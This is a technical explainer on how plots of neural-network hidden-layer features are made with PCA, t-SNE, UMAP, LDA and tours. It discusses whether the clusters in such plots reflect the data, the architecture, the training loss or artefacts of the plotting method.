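# Plots of hidden-layer features in neural networks: do they show the architecture or the training loss?

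## What does a plot of hidden features show, and what could have shaped it?

A neural network classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each class in a fixed list. It works in stages called layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into a new list. The layers between the input and the output are the hidden layers, and researchers often call their outputs features. To find out what a hidden layer distinguishes, researchers commonly run a few thousand inputs through the network, record the layer's numbers for each one, reduce each list to two coordinates and plot it as a dot coloured by class. After training, the dots often form separate clusters, each of a single colour.

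Those islands may reflect groups that existed among the images before any network processed them, and the method that places the dots can add groups of its own. Even where the network produced the islands, its design or its training could be responsible, and a single plot does not separate their effects.

### A ten-class network

MNIST is a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 pixels wide and 28 high, so it is a list of 784 brightness values, and it belongs to one of ten classes. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues trained two kinds of network on this and similar collections for *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016). The simpler kind is a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer. Theirs has four hidden layers of 1,000 units each and an output layer of ten units.

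A unit computes a weighted sum. For unit j,

z_j = b_j + Σ_k w_jk a_k,

where the a_k are the outputs of the previous layer, and the weights w and the bias b are numbers that training adjusts. In the hidden layers the unit then outputs max(0, z_j), so negative sums become zero. One image therefore produces 1,000 numbers in each hidden layer, and those numbers are the layer's activation vector for that image. An activation vector is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Two images lie close together there when they drive the units to similar values, whether or not they look alike to a person.

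The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. From its activation vector, one more set of weighted sums gives ten raw class scores, the logits. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_l exp(z_l).

Training also needs a loss, a formula that scores the output against the correct answer. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy, which equals −ln p_c when c is the single correct class and p_c is the probability the network assigns to it. If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the class "3" for an image of a 3, the loss is about 0.1. If it assigns 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. The training procedure, gradient descent, changes all the weights in small steps that tend to lower the average loss. The only network values in the cross-entropy formula are the output probabilities, so it sets no target for the hidden layers, whose activation vectors change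 only when the weights that produce them do.

The architecture is the design chosen before training: the types of layer, their number and width, any normalisation, and the function each unit applies to its sum. The objective is broader than the loss because it includes the targets. One could train the same network with the same cross-entropy loss for different objectives, such as naming the digit or reporting whether the writing slants to the left.

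### From activation vectors to a picture

The first step in making a plot is to choose the inputs. Rauber and colleagues took 2,000 random test images, which had been kept out of training, from each collection and reused the same 2,000 from plot to plot. The next step is to choose a layer. In a multilayer perceptron, the layer's activation vector can be used as it is. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so its output is a grid, and the plotter must decide how to get a vector from it. If the layer has 64 filters and an 8-by-8 grid, flattening puts all 4,096 numbers into one vector and preserves where each filter responded. Averaging each filter's output over the grid, a form of pooling, leaves 64 numbers and discards the positions. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) instead used the activations at one random position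 in each of one million images, so that each point stood for a patch of an image. The paper warns that the result depends on which images are sampled.

Then the plotter reduces the dimensions. A linear projection plots the vectors along two or three fixed directions; principal component analysis (PCA), the best-known version, picks the directions along which the points spread most. A neighbour embedding, such as t-SNE or UMAP, places the dots so that near neighbours in the full space stay near on the page. All of these methods require choices. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) lists the measure of distance, the number of principal components to keep if PCA comes first, and the method's own settings. A teaching example in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) has only 16 numbers per image, but its t-SNE function still takes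 a perplexity (roughly, how many neighbours count as near), a number of iterations, a learning rate and a seed, the number that fixes the random choices. Changing these can change the picture even when the network is unchanged.

Neither PCA nor t-SNE uses the class labels, so colouring the dots by class does not affect their positions. The colours do influence how a reader groups the dots, because someone who colours them by class will look for classes. Colouring the same dots by background brightness might suggest a different grouping.

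The trained network determines only one part of this, the activation vector that a given image produces at a given layer. The person making the plot chooses the rest. De Bodt and colleagues therefore treat two-dimensional plots as a source of hypotheses and advise against basing definitive claims on them. Analysts are often less cautious. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and found that 75 used t-SNE and 44% gave no specific reason for their choice of method. Analysts often used the coloured plots to illustrate how a trained model tells classes apart, but t-SNE and UMAP are poorly suited to this because they exaggerate the separation.

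### What Rauber and colleagues found

Before these methods existed, Duch (2004), in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, proposed judging a network by inspecting its hidden and output activity. *DeCAF* (2013) used t-SNE to plot two layers of an image classifier. Related classes formed clear clusters near the output but not at the first pooling layer. Rauber and colleagues observed that most such plots had been used as illustrations, and set out to use them as a diagnostic tool.

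They trained a multilayer perceptron and a convolutional network on each of three datasets: MNIST, SVHN (small colour photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). For the convolutional networks, they plotted only the fully connected layers near the output. They measured class separation in a plot with the neighbourhood hit, which is the share of a dot's six nearest dots that belong to its class, averaged over all dots. With ten equally common classes, randomly scattered dots would score about 10%.

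| Test images | What t-SNE received | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Raw pixels | 89.12% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, penultimate layer, before training | 83.78% |
| MNIST | Perceptron, penultimate layer, after training | 98.36% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, penultimate layer, before training | 20.94% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, first hidden layer, after training | 52.78% |
| SVHN | Perceptron, penultimate layer, after training | 67.00% |
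| SVHN | Convolutional network, penultimate layer, after training | 85.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, penultimate layer, after training | 53.43% |

The MNIST rows show that a plot made after training can't, on its own, reveal how much of the separation came from training. Rauber and colleagues had thought it reasonable to expect poor separation from an untrained network, which still has its initial random weights, but it scored 84%, and the pixels alone scored 89%. Training improved on both, but most of the separation was present without it. On house numbers, the same kind of untrained network scored only 21%, so training accounts for far more of what that final plot shows.

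Separation also grew with depth on SVHN, from 53% in the first hidden layer to 67% in the penultimate one. Rauber and colleagues saw the same tendency in most of their networks. On MNIST, they followed individual images through all four hidden layers. Because t-SNE can move whole clusters when the data changes slightly, they started every layer's plot from the same layout. The clusters were mostly in place by the first hidden layer, and the later layers made them tighter.

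The most striking plots came from SVHN, where each digit formed two clusters. One held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds, although the images had not been labelled with this distinction.

Rauber and colleagues inferred from these results that the plots are informative about classification. On SVHN, the convolutional network had better separation and better test accuracy, 94% against 77%, and dots that sat among another class were often images the network got wrong. However, separation in a plot is only loosely related to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, barely half of a dot's neighbours shared its class, yet the network classified 79% of the plotted images correctly. The network used 512 penultimate features, while the plot has only two coordinates. Rauber and colleagues take clear separation as a sign that a task is easy, but do not take poor separation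 as a sign that it is hard. They also concede that a different starting layout might not reproduce the same outliers, but judge the large patterns very unlikely to be artefacts. That seems right for the double clusters, since anyone can check them against the photographs.

### Four possible sources

The house numbers are a case of structure that comes from the data. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) shows another, in which pictures of bags from a clothing collection form two well-separated clusters up to layer 49 of a deep network but merge by about layer 163 or 173. A group can also contain more than one class. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) found that when classifiers for a thousand kinds of object made errors, more than 98% were between classes in the same broad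 group, either natural objects or artefacts. Early layers separated such broad groups after only a few passes through the data, although training did not use the class hierarchy.

The two SVHN networks suggest that architecture affects the features. With the same photographs and plotting method, the convolutional network's penultimate layer separates the digits much better than the perceptron's (85% against 67%). Batch size and some other training settings also differed, but the most likely cause is the convolutional design, which detects the same local patterns everywhere in the image.

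The loss can also change the features when the architecture stays the same. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ordinary labels and again with label smoothing, which here sets the target probability to 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. This is equivalent to using a different loss with the original labels. In a linear projection of the penultimate layer, the clusters were broad with ordinary labels and much tighter with label smoothing. Accuracy was almost the same, at 86.8% with ordinary labels and 86.7% with smoothing.

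The plotting method can also produce clusters that are not in the data. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions, with no network or classes involved. At a perplexity of 2, the plot seemed to contain dramatic clusters. The problem is not limited to unusual settings. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that one cannot reliably infer from a t-SNE plot how strongly the input was clustered. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) points out that on some data the clusters change from one run to the next.

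These sources do not each account for a separate part of a plot. The contrast between light and dark digits came from the photographs, but the network affected how much of it reached the penultimate layer. The double clusters were more distinct in the convolutional network than in the perceptron.

### Architecture or loss: two experiments

Any effects of architecture and loss on hidden features are easier to study separately, with an experiment for each. To test the loss, one trains the same architecture on the same data with different losses and compares the same layer in each network. To test the architecture, one varies the design while keeping the loss and data fixed. Both might matter a great deal, or neither, and the answer may differ between the penultimate layer and an earlier hidden layer. Each experiment also needs repeats with new seeds, since two training runs that differ only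 in their random start will not give identical features.

Rauber and colleagues' work is relevant only to the architecture question, because they describe a single loss and do not vary it. That loss is the cross-entropy above, which they call negative log-likelihood.

Suppose someone retrained their SVHN network with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and the double clusters remained. This would rule out the differences between the two losses as the cause, but it wouldn't show whether the clusters came from the data, the architecture or something both losses share. The photographs would still contain light and dark digits, and that difference could pass through the network under either loss. The ten digit clusters would probably remain too, because both losses reward the network for telling the digits apart.

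Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made the role of the data easier to see by creating images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours so that none predicted another. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, to name one of the three. In networks trained to name the shape, a linear classifier could still recover the colour from the activations with better than chance accuracy, though less well than before training. The shape labels contained no information about colour, so that information came from the images, and training had only partly suppressed it.

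Rauber and colleagues tested whether the double clusters came from the data by changing the house-number images. They blurred each photograph slightly, replaced it with a greyscale map of its edges, on which light and dark digits look much the same, and trained the networks again. The double clusters disappeared from both networks, though the convolutional architecture had not changed. Test accuracy rose by 3.96 percentage points for the perceptron and 0.65 for the convolutional network. The edge map also discards colour, so the test does not perfectly isolate the effect of light versus dark digits.

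## What do linear projections of a layer keep, and what do they lose?

A linear projection plots each activation vector as a dot whose coordinates are two weighted sums of the vector's entries. Let a and b be perpendicular unit vectors in the layer's space. The activation vector x is plotted at (a·x, b·x), where a·x = Σ_k a_k x_k. Every input gets the same weights, so once a and b are fixed, the position of one dot does not depend on the others. An analyst can add new images, or plot the same layer later in training, on the same axes.

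A linear projection onto two perpendicular unit vectors, a and b, can shrink the distance between two activation vectors but never stretch it. If the activation vectors differ by d, their squared distance in the plot is (a·d)² + (b·d)². Their squared distance in the layer is that sum plus the squared components of d along the remaining perpendicular directions. So if every dot in one cluster is at least 5 units from every dot in another, the corresponding activation vectors are at least 5 units apart too.

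A linear plot along two perpendicular, unit-length directions never stretches the distances between vectors, so a gap in the plot is evidence of a gap in the layer. If the two directions meet at a narrow angle instead, the plot can stretch distances by a factor of up to √2, or about 1.4. Even with perpendicular directions, dots that coincide may represent vectors that lie far apart in a direction the plane leaves out. *dtour* (2026), which presents a tool for viewing data through many projections, notes that any single projection hides all structure perpendicular to its plane.

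### Principal component analysis

PCA is a rule for choosing the plane. Take n inputs and a layer of p units. The analyst first centres the data by subtracting from each unit its average over the n inputs. The next step is to compute the covariance matrix S, a p-by-p table whose entry for units j and k is

S_jk = (1/(n−1)) Σ_i x_ij x_ik.

The entry is positive when the two units tend to rise and fall together. The variance of the data along a unit-length direction a is aᵀSa. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the direction with the most variance must satisfy Sa = λa, which makes it an eigenvector of S, and that the eigenvalue λ is the variance along it. The plot uses the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. It keeps a share of the variance equal to

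(λ_1 + λ_2) / (λ_1 + λ_2 + … + λ_p).

The plane of the first two principal components minimizes the total squared distance between the original points and their projections. In one of Jolliffe and Cadima's examples, nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth, the first two axes account for 78.8% and 16.7% of the variance, so the flat picture is very close to the nine-dimensional one. The sign of each axis is arbitrary, so two programs can return mirror images of the same plot. The axes also depend on scale, because a unit with large outputs contributes more variance. Dividing each unit's outputs by their standard deviation beforehand gives different axes.

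Variance is only a rough guide to what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small perceptron on lists of 32 zeros and ones. It had to report the value of one input (the easy feature) and, through a separate output, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd (the hard feature). It performed both tasks perfectly on test data. Yet the two leading principal components of its penultimate layer showed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with odd and even sums mixed within each. Discussing the same experiment in *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

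Later components held the information about the sum, but someone who saw only the plot might conclude that the network had ignored it. Each feature fed the same kind of two-way decision, so the imbalance did not arise because one mattered more to the output. Training the network on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute the rest to the many ways a network can compute a complex feature, which spread the feature's variance over more directions.

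### Ten equally spaced classes

PCA can also fail when the classes are perfectly separated. Suppose each of ten classes has shrunk to a single point and all ten points are equally far apart. Penultimate layers often approach this arrangement late in training (neural collapse, covered in a later section). We can write the class centres as (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and so on, with ten coordinates each. Every pair is √2 apart.

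If the classes have equal numbers of images, centring subtracts 0.1 from every coordinate. Each point's coordinates then sum to zero, so the points occupy only nine dimensions. The covariance matrix is proportional to I − J/10, where I is the identity matrix and J is a matrix of ones. It has nine equal eigenvalues and one that is zero, so two PCA axes keep 2/9 of the variance, or about 22%.

With nine equal eigenvalues, there is no leading pair. Every plane through the centre of those nine dimensions keeps the same 22% of the variance, but the plots can look very different. In one plane, three of the classes form an equilateral triangle at their true distances, and the other seven land on a single point in the middle. In another, the ten classes form a regular ring, with neighbours at about a fifth of their true distance and opposite classes at 63%. The ring suggests an order among the classes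 that doesn't exist in the layer. Rounding errors or small irregularities in the data determine which plane the software returns.

Real layers are less symmetrical, but the problem does occur. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) found that the first two principal components of a classifier's ten output probabilities were not substantially better than the third. They add that if some classes have more images, PCA will favour those classes. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen found a similar problem in the hidden layers of VGG, a convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. When they fitted PCA to all ten classes, planes, cars, ships and trucks overlapped heavily. When they fitted it to those four classes alone, the same activation vectors from the later layers formed four long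 clouds extending from a common origin.

### Axes chosen with the labels

Three points always lie in a plane, so a plot restricted to three class centres can show their distances exactly. Müller and colleagues used this to build the projection behind their label-smoothing plots. Each class k has a list of weights w_k in the final layer, and its logit is x·w_k, with the bias included as one more weight. They treat w_k as a template for the class, because

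‖x − w_k‖² = x·x − 2x·w_k + w_k·w_k.

The first term is the same for every class, and the last usually varies little between classes, so a larger logit means the activation vector is closer to that class's template.

The plot uses three classes, such as airplane, automobile and bird, and two perpendicular unit directions in the plane through their templates. One direction can run from the first template to the second. The other then follows the line from the first template to the third, with the part along the first direction removed. The plot shows the penultimate activation vectors of images from the three classes, projected onto this plane. The construction works only at the penultimate layer, since an intermediate layer has no such templates. Leaving out the other classes makes sense because, in the equally spaced example, all seven would land in the middle of the triangle and look like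 one group.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also uses the labels, but it works at any layer. It looks for directions along which the class averages are far apart compared with the spread inside each class, by maximising

aᵀBa / aᵀWa,

where B is the covariance of the class averages and W is the covariance within classes. Imagine two long, thin clouds lying side by side. PCA would pick the long direction, along which they overlap, while LDA would pick the short one, which separates them. For ten classes LDA gives up to nine useful axes, so a flat plot still has to leave most of them out. Its axes need not be perpendicular, and software often rescales them, in which case the guarantee about distances no longer holds.

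### Separation by chance

More seriously, label-based axes can separate classes that do not differ. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests*, drew two samples of 50 points from the same distribution in 1,000 dimensions. They trained a linear classifier to tell the samples apart and projected the points onto the direction it found. The two groups looked very well separated.

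An axis in 1,000 dimensions has 1,000 adjustable weights, and each point imposes only one condition on them. With 100 points, many axes can put all of one group at 0 and all of the other at 1. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) shows that with n points in two classes, once the number of dimensions reaches n − 1, there are directions along which all the points in each class project to a single value.

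Pires and Branco (2024), in *Surprising Geometrical Properties of High-Dimension Low-Sample Size Data*, proved a stronger result for two-dimensional plots. If n points have at least n − 1 dimensions and contain no redundancies such as exact duplicates, then for any two-dimensional arrangement of n dots, some projection of the points matches it apart from scale and orientation. They demonstrated this with 400 face photographs of 10,304 pixels each.

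Layer plots can easily cross this threshold. A flattened convolutional layer with 4,096 numbers, plotted for 2,000 images, is well past it. A layer of 1,000 units plotted for the same images is not, but the effect sets in gradually. Pires and Branco searched for projections that would separate 62 tissue samples into tumour and normal, and the split was already noticeable with 10 randomly chosen genes. That case is less clear than the one with random points, because tumours and normal tissue may really differ in those genes. However, *Using visual statistical inference to better understand random class separations* (2015) draws on a published genetic study that mistook this kind of separation for a real one.

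Even equal spacing can arise without training. Hall, Marron and Neeman (2005), in *Geometric representation of high dimension, low sample size data*, showed that as the number of dimensions grows, a fixed number of random points tends towards the corners of a regular simplex, where all distances are equal. This applies to individual points, so it would not make hundreds of images of the same class gather at one corner.

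To check any label-based plot, Wei and colleagues propose shuffling the labels, refitting the axis and measuring the separation, and repeating this many times. If the real labels do not give clearly more separation than the shuffled ones, chance could explain the result. In their random example, the shuffled labels separated just as well as the real ones. Another check is to fit the axes on one set of images and plot a different set, because a chance separation will not carry over. Müller and colleagues plotted training and validation images side by side, and in one network a cluster that was very tight for the training images was spread out for the validation images. PCA avoids this particular error because it ignores the labels.

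### Tours

If one projection hides too much, an analyst can use a tour, an animation that moves smoothly through many projections. *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) defines a tour as a changing plot Y_t = XA_t, where X holds the centred data and A_t holds the two perpendicular directions used at time t. Each frame is an ordinary linear projection with the usual guarantee. Because the dots move continuously, a viewer can follow a group from a frame where it is distinct to one where it overlaps its neighbours.

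A grand tour moves through random planes and, given enough time, comes close to every possible view. Li and colleagues applied it to small convolutional networks, mostly to the ten output probabilities. Each axis represents the network's confidence in one class, so an image split evenly between two classes lands halfway between their corners. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle with most of the uncertain images near its edges, which means the network usually divided its probability between two of the three classes. Pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, where the network divided its probability among all three. Both views came from dragging the axes by hand, which the tour's software can allow because every frame is a linear projection.

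A grand tour can also help trace patterns back into the hidden layers. The matrix of weights between two layers can be split into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. Because a grand tour already passes through rotations, the animation can leave them out and show each linear step as a stretch, so viewers can follow the same group of dots from layer to layer. On Fashion-MNIST, the shoes stood apart from the other clothes as early as layer 5. The method is harder to apply to larger networks because their convolutional layers are very wide and their layers may not form a single sequence.

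Random projections of a wide layer tend to hide the separation between classes. Suppose two classes in a 1,000-unit layer have centres 20 apart, and each class has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The classes are completely separate along the line between their centres. In a random plane, the typical distance between the centres falls to 20 × √(2/1000), or about 0.9, so the classes overlap. A grand tour of this layer would show an almost featureless cloud for a very long time.

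Guided tours deal with this by choosing the planes. *Visual Diagnostics for Constrained Optimisation with Application to Guided Tours* (2021) describes a common method, in which a program searches for projections that score highly on some measure of interest, such as clustering, and the animation moves between them. Hoyt and Owen instead fixed the route in advance. For each class, they found the direction in which its images varied most, and they toured only the space spanned by these ten directions. The directions depend on the labels, but Hoyt and Owen did not choose them to maximise the separation between classes, so they are less likely than LDA axes to show separation that arose by chance.

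One study toured linear projections of two networks, VGG on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST. In random planes within the space of the ten class directions, the classes appeared as comet shapes pointing away from a shared core, but how they related to each other was clearer in planes built from pairs of class directions. In VGG, the directions for cars and trucks were roughly parallel in the early layers and nearly perpendicular by layer 18. At layer 30, trucks still tended to have positive values on the car axis. By layer 46 their values were negative and the angle between the two clouds exceeded 90 degrees, as if these easily confused classes were opposites. The airplane and ship classes did not reverse in this way.

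The comets appeared about a quarter of the way through ResNet-50, by layer 49, and about halfway through VGG, by layer 30. The architecture may not explain this difference, because the two networks also processed different images, and ResNet-50 started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, while VGG started from random ones. Hoyt and Owen attribute the early organisation in ResNet-50 to its pretrained start.

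Their class-specific directions also revealed a division among the sandal images that the t-SNE plots had not clearly shown. In the intermediate layers of ResNet-50, these images formed two humps along the sandal direction, with flat sandals at one end and high heels at the other. The humps faded in later layers, but much earlier than the split between the two kinds of bag did. Like that split, this one must have come from the photographs, perhaps with some contribution from the ImageNet weights.

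## How do t-SNE and UMAP place the points?

t-SNE and UMAP adjust the coordinates of every dot until dots with neighbouring activation vectors sit near each other, instead of projecting the layer onto fixed directions. This helps when ten classes are equally far apart. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) scattered 100 points around each corner of such an arrangement, and t-SNE separated the groups but PCA did not. Unlike in a linear plot, however, a gap on the page can be much wider than the gap in the layer, and the axes have no meaning.

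### Neighbour probabilities in the layer

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008) introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. The program begins by turning distances between activation vectors into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²).

For each image i, these probabilities sum to 1 over all the other images, and the nearest ones get the largest shares. The width σ_i controls how quickly the shares fall with distance. The analyst does not choose the widths directly, but picks a single perplexity for the whole plot. The program then searches for the σ_i at which

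2^H(i) = perplexity, where H(i) = −Σ_j p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i).

Perplexity works as an effective number of neighbours, because an image with k equally likely neighbours and no others would have a perplexity of k. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values. Most programs now default to 30, according to *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings* (Böhm, Berens and Kobak, 2020).

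Suppose four images, A to D, have activation vectors that lie along a line at 0, 1, 3 and 7, and the perplexity is set to 2. The squared distances from A are 1, 9 and 49. With σ_A = 2.43, the exponentials are 0.919, 0.466 and 0.016, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.656, 0.333 and 0.011. The entropy H of these three numbers is 1 bit, so the perplexity is 2¹ = 2, as required. The same search for σ for the other images gives the rest of the table.

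| Image | Position | Width σ | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Share for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.43 | – | 0.656 | 0.333 | 0.011 |
| B | 1 | 1.86 | 0.604 | – | 0.392 | 0.004 |
| C | 3 | 1.45 | 0.223 | 0.736 | – | 0.042 |
| D | 7 | 2.60 | 0.067 | 0.174 | 0.760 | – |

The shares are lopsided. C receives 76% of D's total, while D receives only 4% of C's. To get one number per pair, the program averages the two directions and divides by the number of images n:

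p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n.

This gives 0.100 for C and D, and 0.069 for A and C. t-SNE treats C and D as closer neighbours than A and C, even though they are farther apart (4 units against 3), because C is D's nearest neighbour. Each image's probabilities p_ij add up to more than 1/(2n) however isolated it is, so even an outlier has neighbours that pull on it.

### Similarities in the plot

The program also computes a similarity for each pair of dots. If y_i and y_j are their positions on the page,

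q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_{k≠l} (1 + ‖y_k − y_l‖²)⁻¹.

The plot's formula, 1/(1 + d²), falls off much more slowly with distance than the exponential used in the layer. The exponential exp(−d²) drops to 0.01 at a distance of about 2.1, whereas 1/(1 + d²) reaches 0.01 only at about 10. Van der Maaten and Hinton chose the slower formula because vectors at a moderate distance in the layer can't all fit at a moderate distance on the page. In ten dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only four. An earlier method, SNE, used an exponential for the plot too, and many weak attractions between dots pulled them together in the middle, whereas the slower formula lets them spread out.

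t-SNE looks for dot positions that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between the two sets of numbers:

C = Σ_{i≠j} p_ij ln(p_ij / q_ij).

The measure is not symmetric, and it penalises drawing close neighbours far apart much more than drawing distant points close together. A pair of close neighbours drawn far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the sum. A pair with the values swapped adds nothing directly. It increases the sum only indirectly, because the q values must total 1 and a larger q for one pair leaves less for the others.

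An exact copy of the layer does not minimize the divergence. Suppose the dots for A to D sit at 0, 1, 3 and 7 on the page, as they do in the layer. For A and B, q is then 0.276 and p is 0.158. For C and D, q is 0.032 and p is 0.100. The divergence is about 0.17, and t-SNE can lower it by moving the dots.

### Moving the dots

The program uses gradient descent, as in training a network, but it adjusts positions instead of weights. The gradient for dot i is

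∂C/∂y_i = 4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²).

Each dot moves a small distance against its gradient. Two dots attract each other if their p is larger than their q, and repel if it is smaller. In the example, one step with a learning rate of 1 moves A to −0.22, B to 1.29 and D to 6.93, while C barely moves. This spreads the closest pair apart and brings the isolated image closer to the others.

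A full run, as van der Maaten and Hinton carried it out, goes as follows:

1. Compute every p_ij once from the activation vectors.
2. Place the dots at random, very close to the centre.
3. Compute every q_ij and the gradient from the current positions.
4. Update the positions by y(t) = y(t−1) − η ∂C/∂y + α(y(t−1) − y(t−2)), where η is the learning rate and the last term, called momentum, continues part of the previous move.
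5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, 1,000 times in all.

Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p_ij by 4 during the first 50 rounds, which they called early exaggeration. This strengthens the attraction between neighbours and pulls them into tight groups, leaving empty space for whole groups to move past one another. Current programs usually multiply by 12 for 250 rounds.

Van der Maaten and Hinton tested t-SNE on MNIST pixels, with no network involved. In one version, they computed the probabilities from all 60,000 images but plotted only 6,000. The ten digit classes separated clearly, and sevens with a crossbar formed a small cluster of their own. When they classified each image by the label of its nearest neighbour, the error was 5.75% with all 784 pixel values and 5.13% with the two plot coordinates, so t-SNE kept the information this classifier needed. The low error on raw pixels fits the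 high score that Rauber and colleagues found for them.

### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) use algebraic topology to justify UMAP, but the program simply builds a graph of neighbours and then lays it out on the page.

To build the graph, it links each activation vector to its k nearest neighbours, with k = 15 by default. A link from i to j has the weight

exp(−(d_ij − ρ_i) / σ_i),

where d_ij is the distance between them and ρ_i is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour. The nearest neighbour therefore always has weight 1. The program sets σ_i so that the k weights sum to log₂ k, about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. If i and j give their link different weights a and b, it combines them as a + b − ab.

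UMAP first places the dots using Laplacian eigenmaps, a method that computes positions from the graph. It then goes through the links repeatedly, selecting each with a probability equal to its weight. Each time it selects a link, it pulls the two linked dots together, then pushes one of them away from five other dots chosen at random.

The analyst mainly adjusts k and a minimum distance, which limits how tightly the dots can pack. Raising k shows more of the broad structure but averages out fine detail, and a small k can break the graph into disconnected pieces.

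The random sampling was meant only to save time. The objective in McInnes and colleagues' paper has nearly every unlinked pair repel at full strength, and 70,000 images form more than two billion pairs. But Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, showed that the shortcut changes the objective. On average, the repulsion between i and j has a weight of

(d_i + d_j)m / 2n,

where d_i is the total weight of the links at i, m is the number of random dots per link and n is the number of images. For the 70,000 images of MNIST at default settings, this is about 0.0003 instead of nearly 1.

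With so little repulsion, almost any link pulls its two dots as close together as possible. The optimal similarity for a link of weight w is w/(w + r), where r is the repulsion weight and a similarity of 1 means that the dots coincide. At r = 0.0003, the optimal similarity is 0.9997 for the strongest links (w = 1) and 0.997 for a link of weight 0.1. UMAP therefore uses information about which vectors are neighbours, but almost no information about how near they are.

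Damrich and Hamprecht confirmed this on gene-activity data from worm cells by reversing the weights, so that each cell had its strongest link to the farthest of its neighbours. The plot looked much the same, and if anything slightly better. They also ran UMAP on 1,000 points from a flat ring, with the points' original positions as the starting layout. UMAP should have left the points in place, but it squeezed the ring's width almost to a line.

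### How different are the two plots?

Böhm and colleagues found that most of the differences between t-SNE and UMAP hardly matter, although the usual descriptions make the methods sound unrelated. Replacing either method's weights with a plain record of which points are neighbours barely changed the plots. The balance between attraction and repulsion mattered much more. When they multiplied t-SNE's attraction by about 4 for the whole run, instead of only the early rounds, the result closely resembled UMAP's on MNIST and the other datasets they tried.

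On MNIST, ordinary t-SNE filled most of the page with ten digit clusters. With four times the attraction, the clusters shrank, wide gaps opened and two groups of similar digits appeared, 4/7/9 and 3/5/8. Ordinary t-SNE kept 34% of each image's 15 nearest neighbours in the data among the 15 nearest dots, while the version with four times the attraction kept only 12%, and UMAP kept about the same. Damrich, Böhm and colleagues (2022), in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning*, traced the difference between t-SNE and UMAP to one constant in the objective. Raising it from t-SNE's value to UMAP's tightened the clusters in the same data. The compact clusters in a UMAP plot are therefore partly a product of the method, and an analyst who switched from t-SNE to UMAP between two networks could mistake the change for a difference in the networks' features.

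Stronger attraction can recover broad structure that ordinary t-SNE loses. Böhm and colleagues generated 20 groups of points in a row, spaced far enough apart that only a few neighbour links joined each group to the next. Ordinary t-SNE, run from a random start without early exaggeration, showed 20 separate clusters but lost their order. Multiplying the attraction by 30 recovered the order but made the individual groups almost invisible. They recommend ordinary t-SNE for fine clusters and local neighbourhoods, and stronger attraction or UMAP for broad, continuous structure.

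### Where the dots start

Both methods mostly pull near neighbours together, so the large-scale arrangement of a plot depends heavily on where the points start. In an earlier comparison, Becht and colleagues concluded that UMAP preserves the large-scale structure of the data better than t-SNE. Kobak and Linderman (2021), in *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, pointed out that the t-SNE programs in that comparison had started from random positions, while UMAP had started from Laplacian eigenmaps. They repeated the comparison with both kinds of starting position on three datasets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells.

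| Method and start | Correlation of distances in data and plot | Correlation of positions between a subsample's plot and the full plot |
|---|---|---|
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30–0.70 | 0.49–0.98 |
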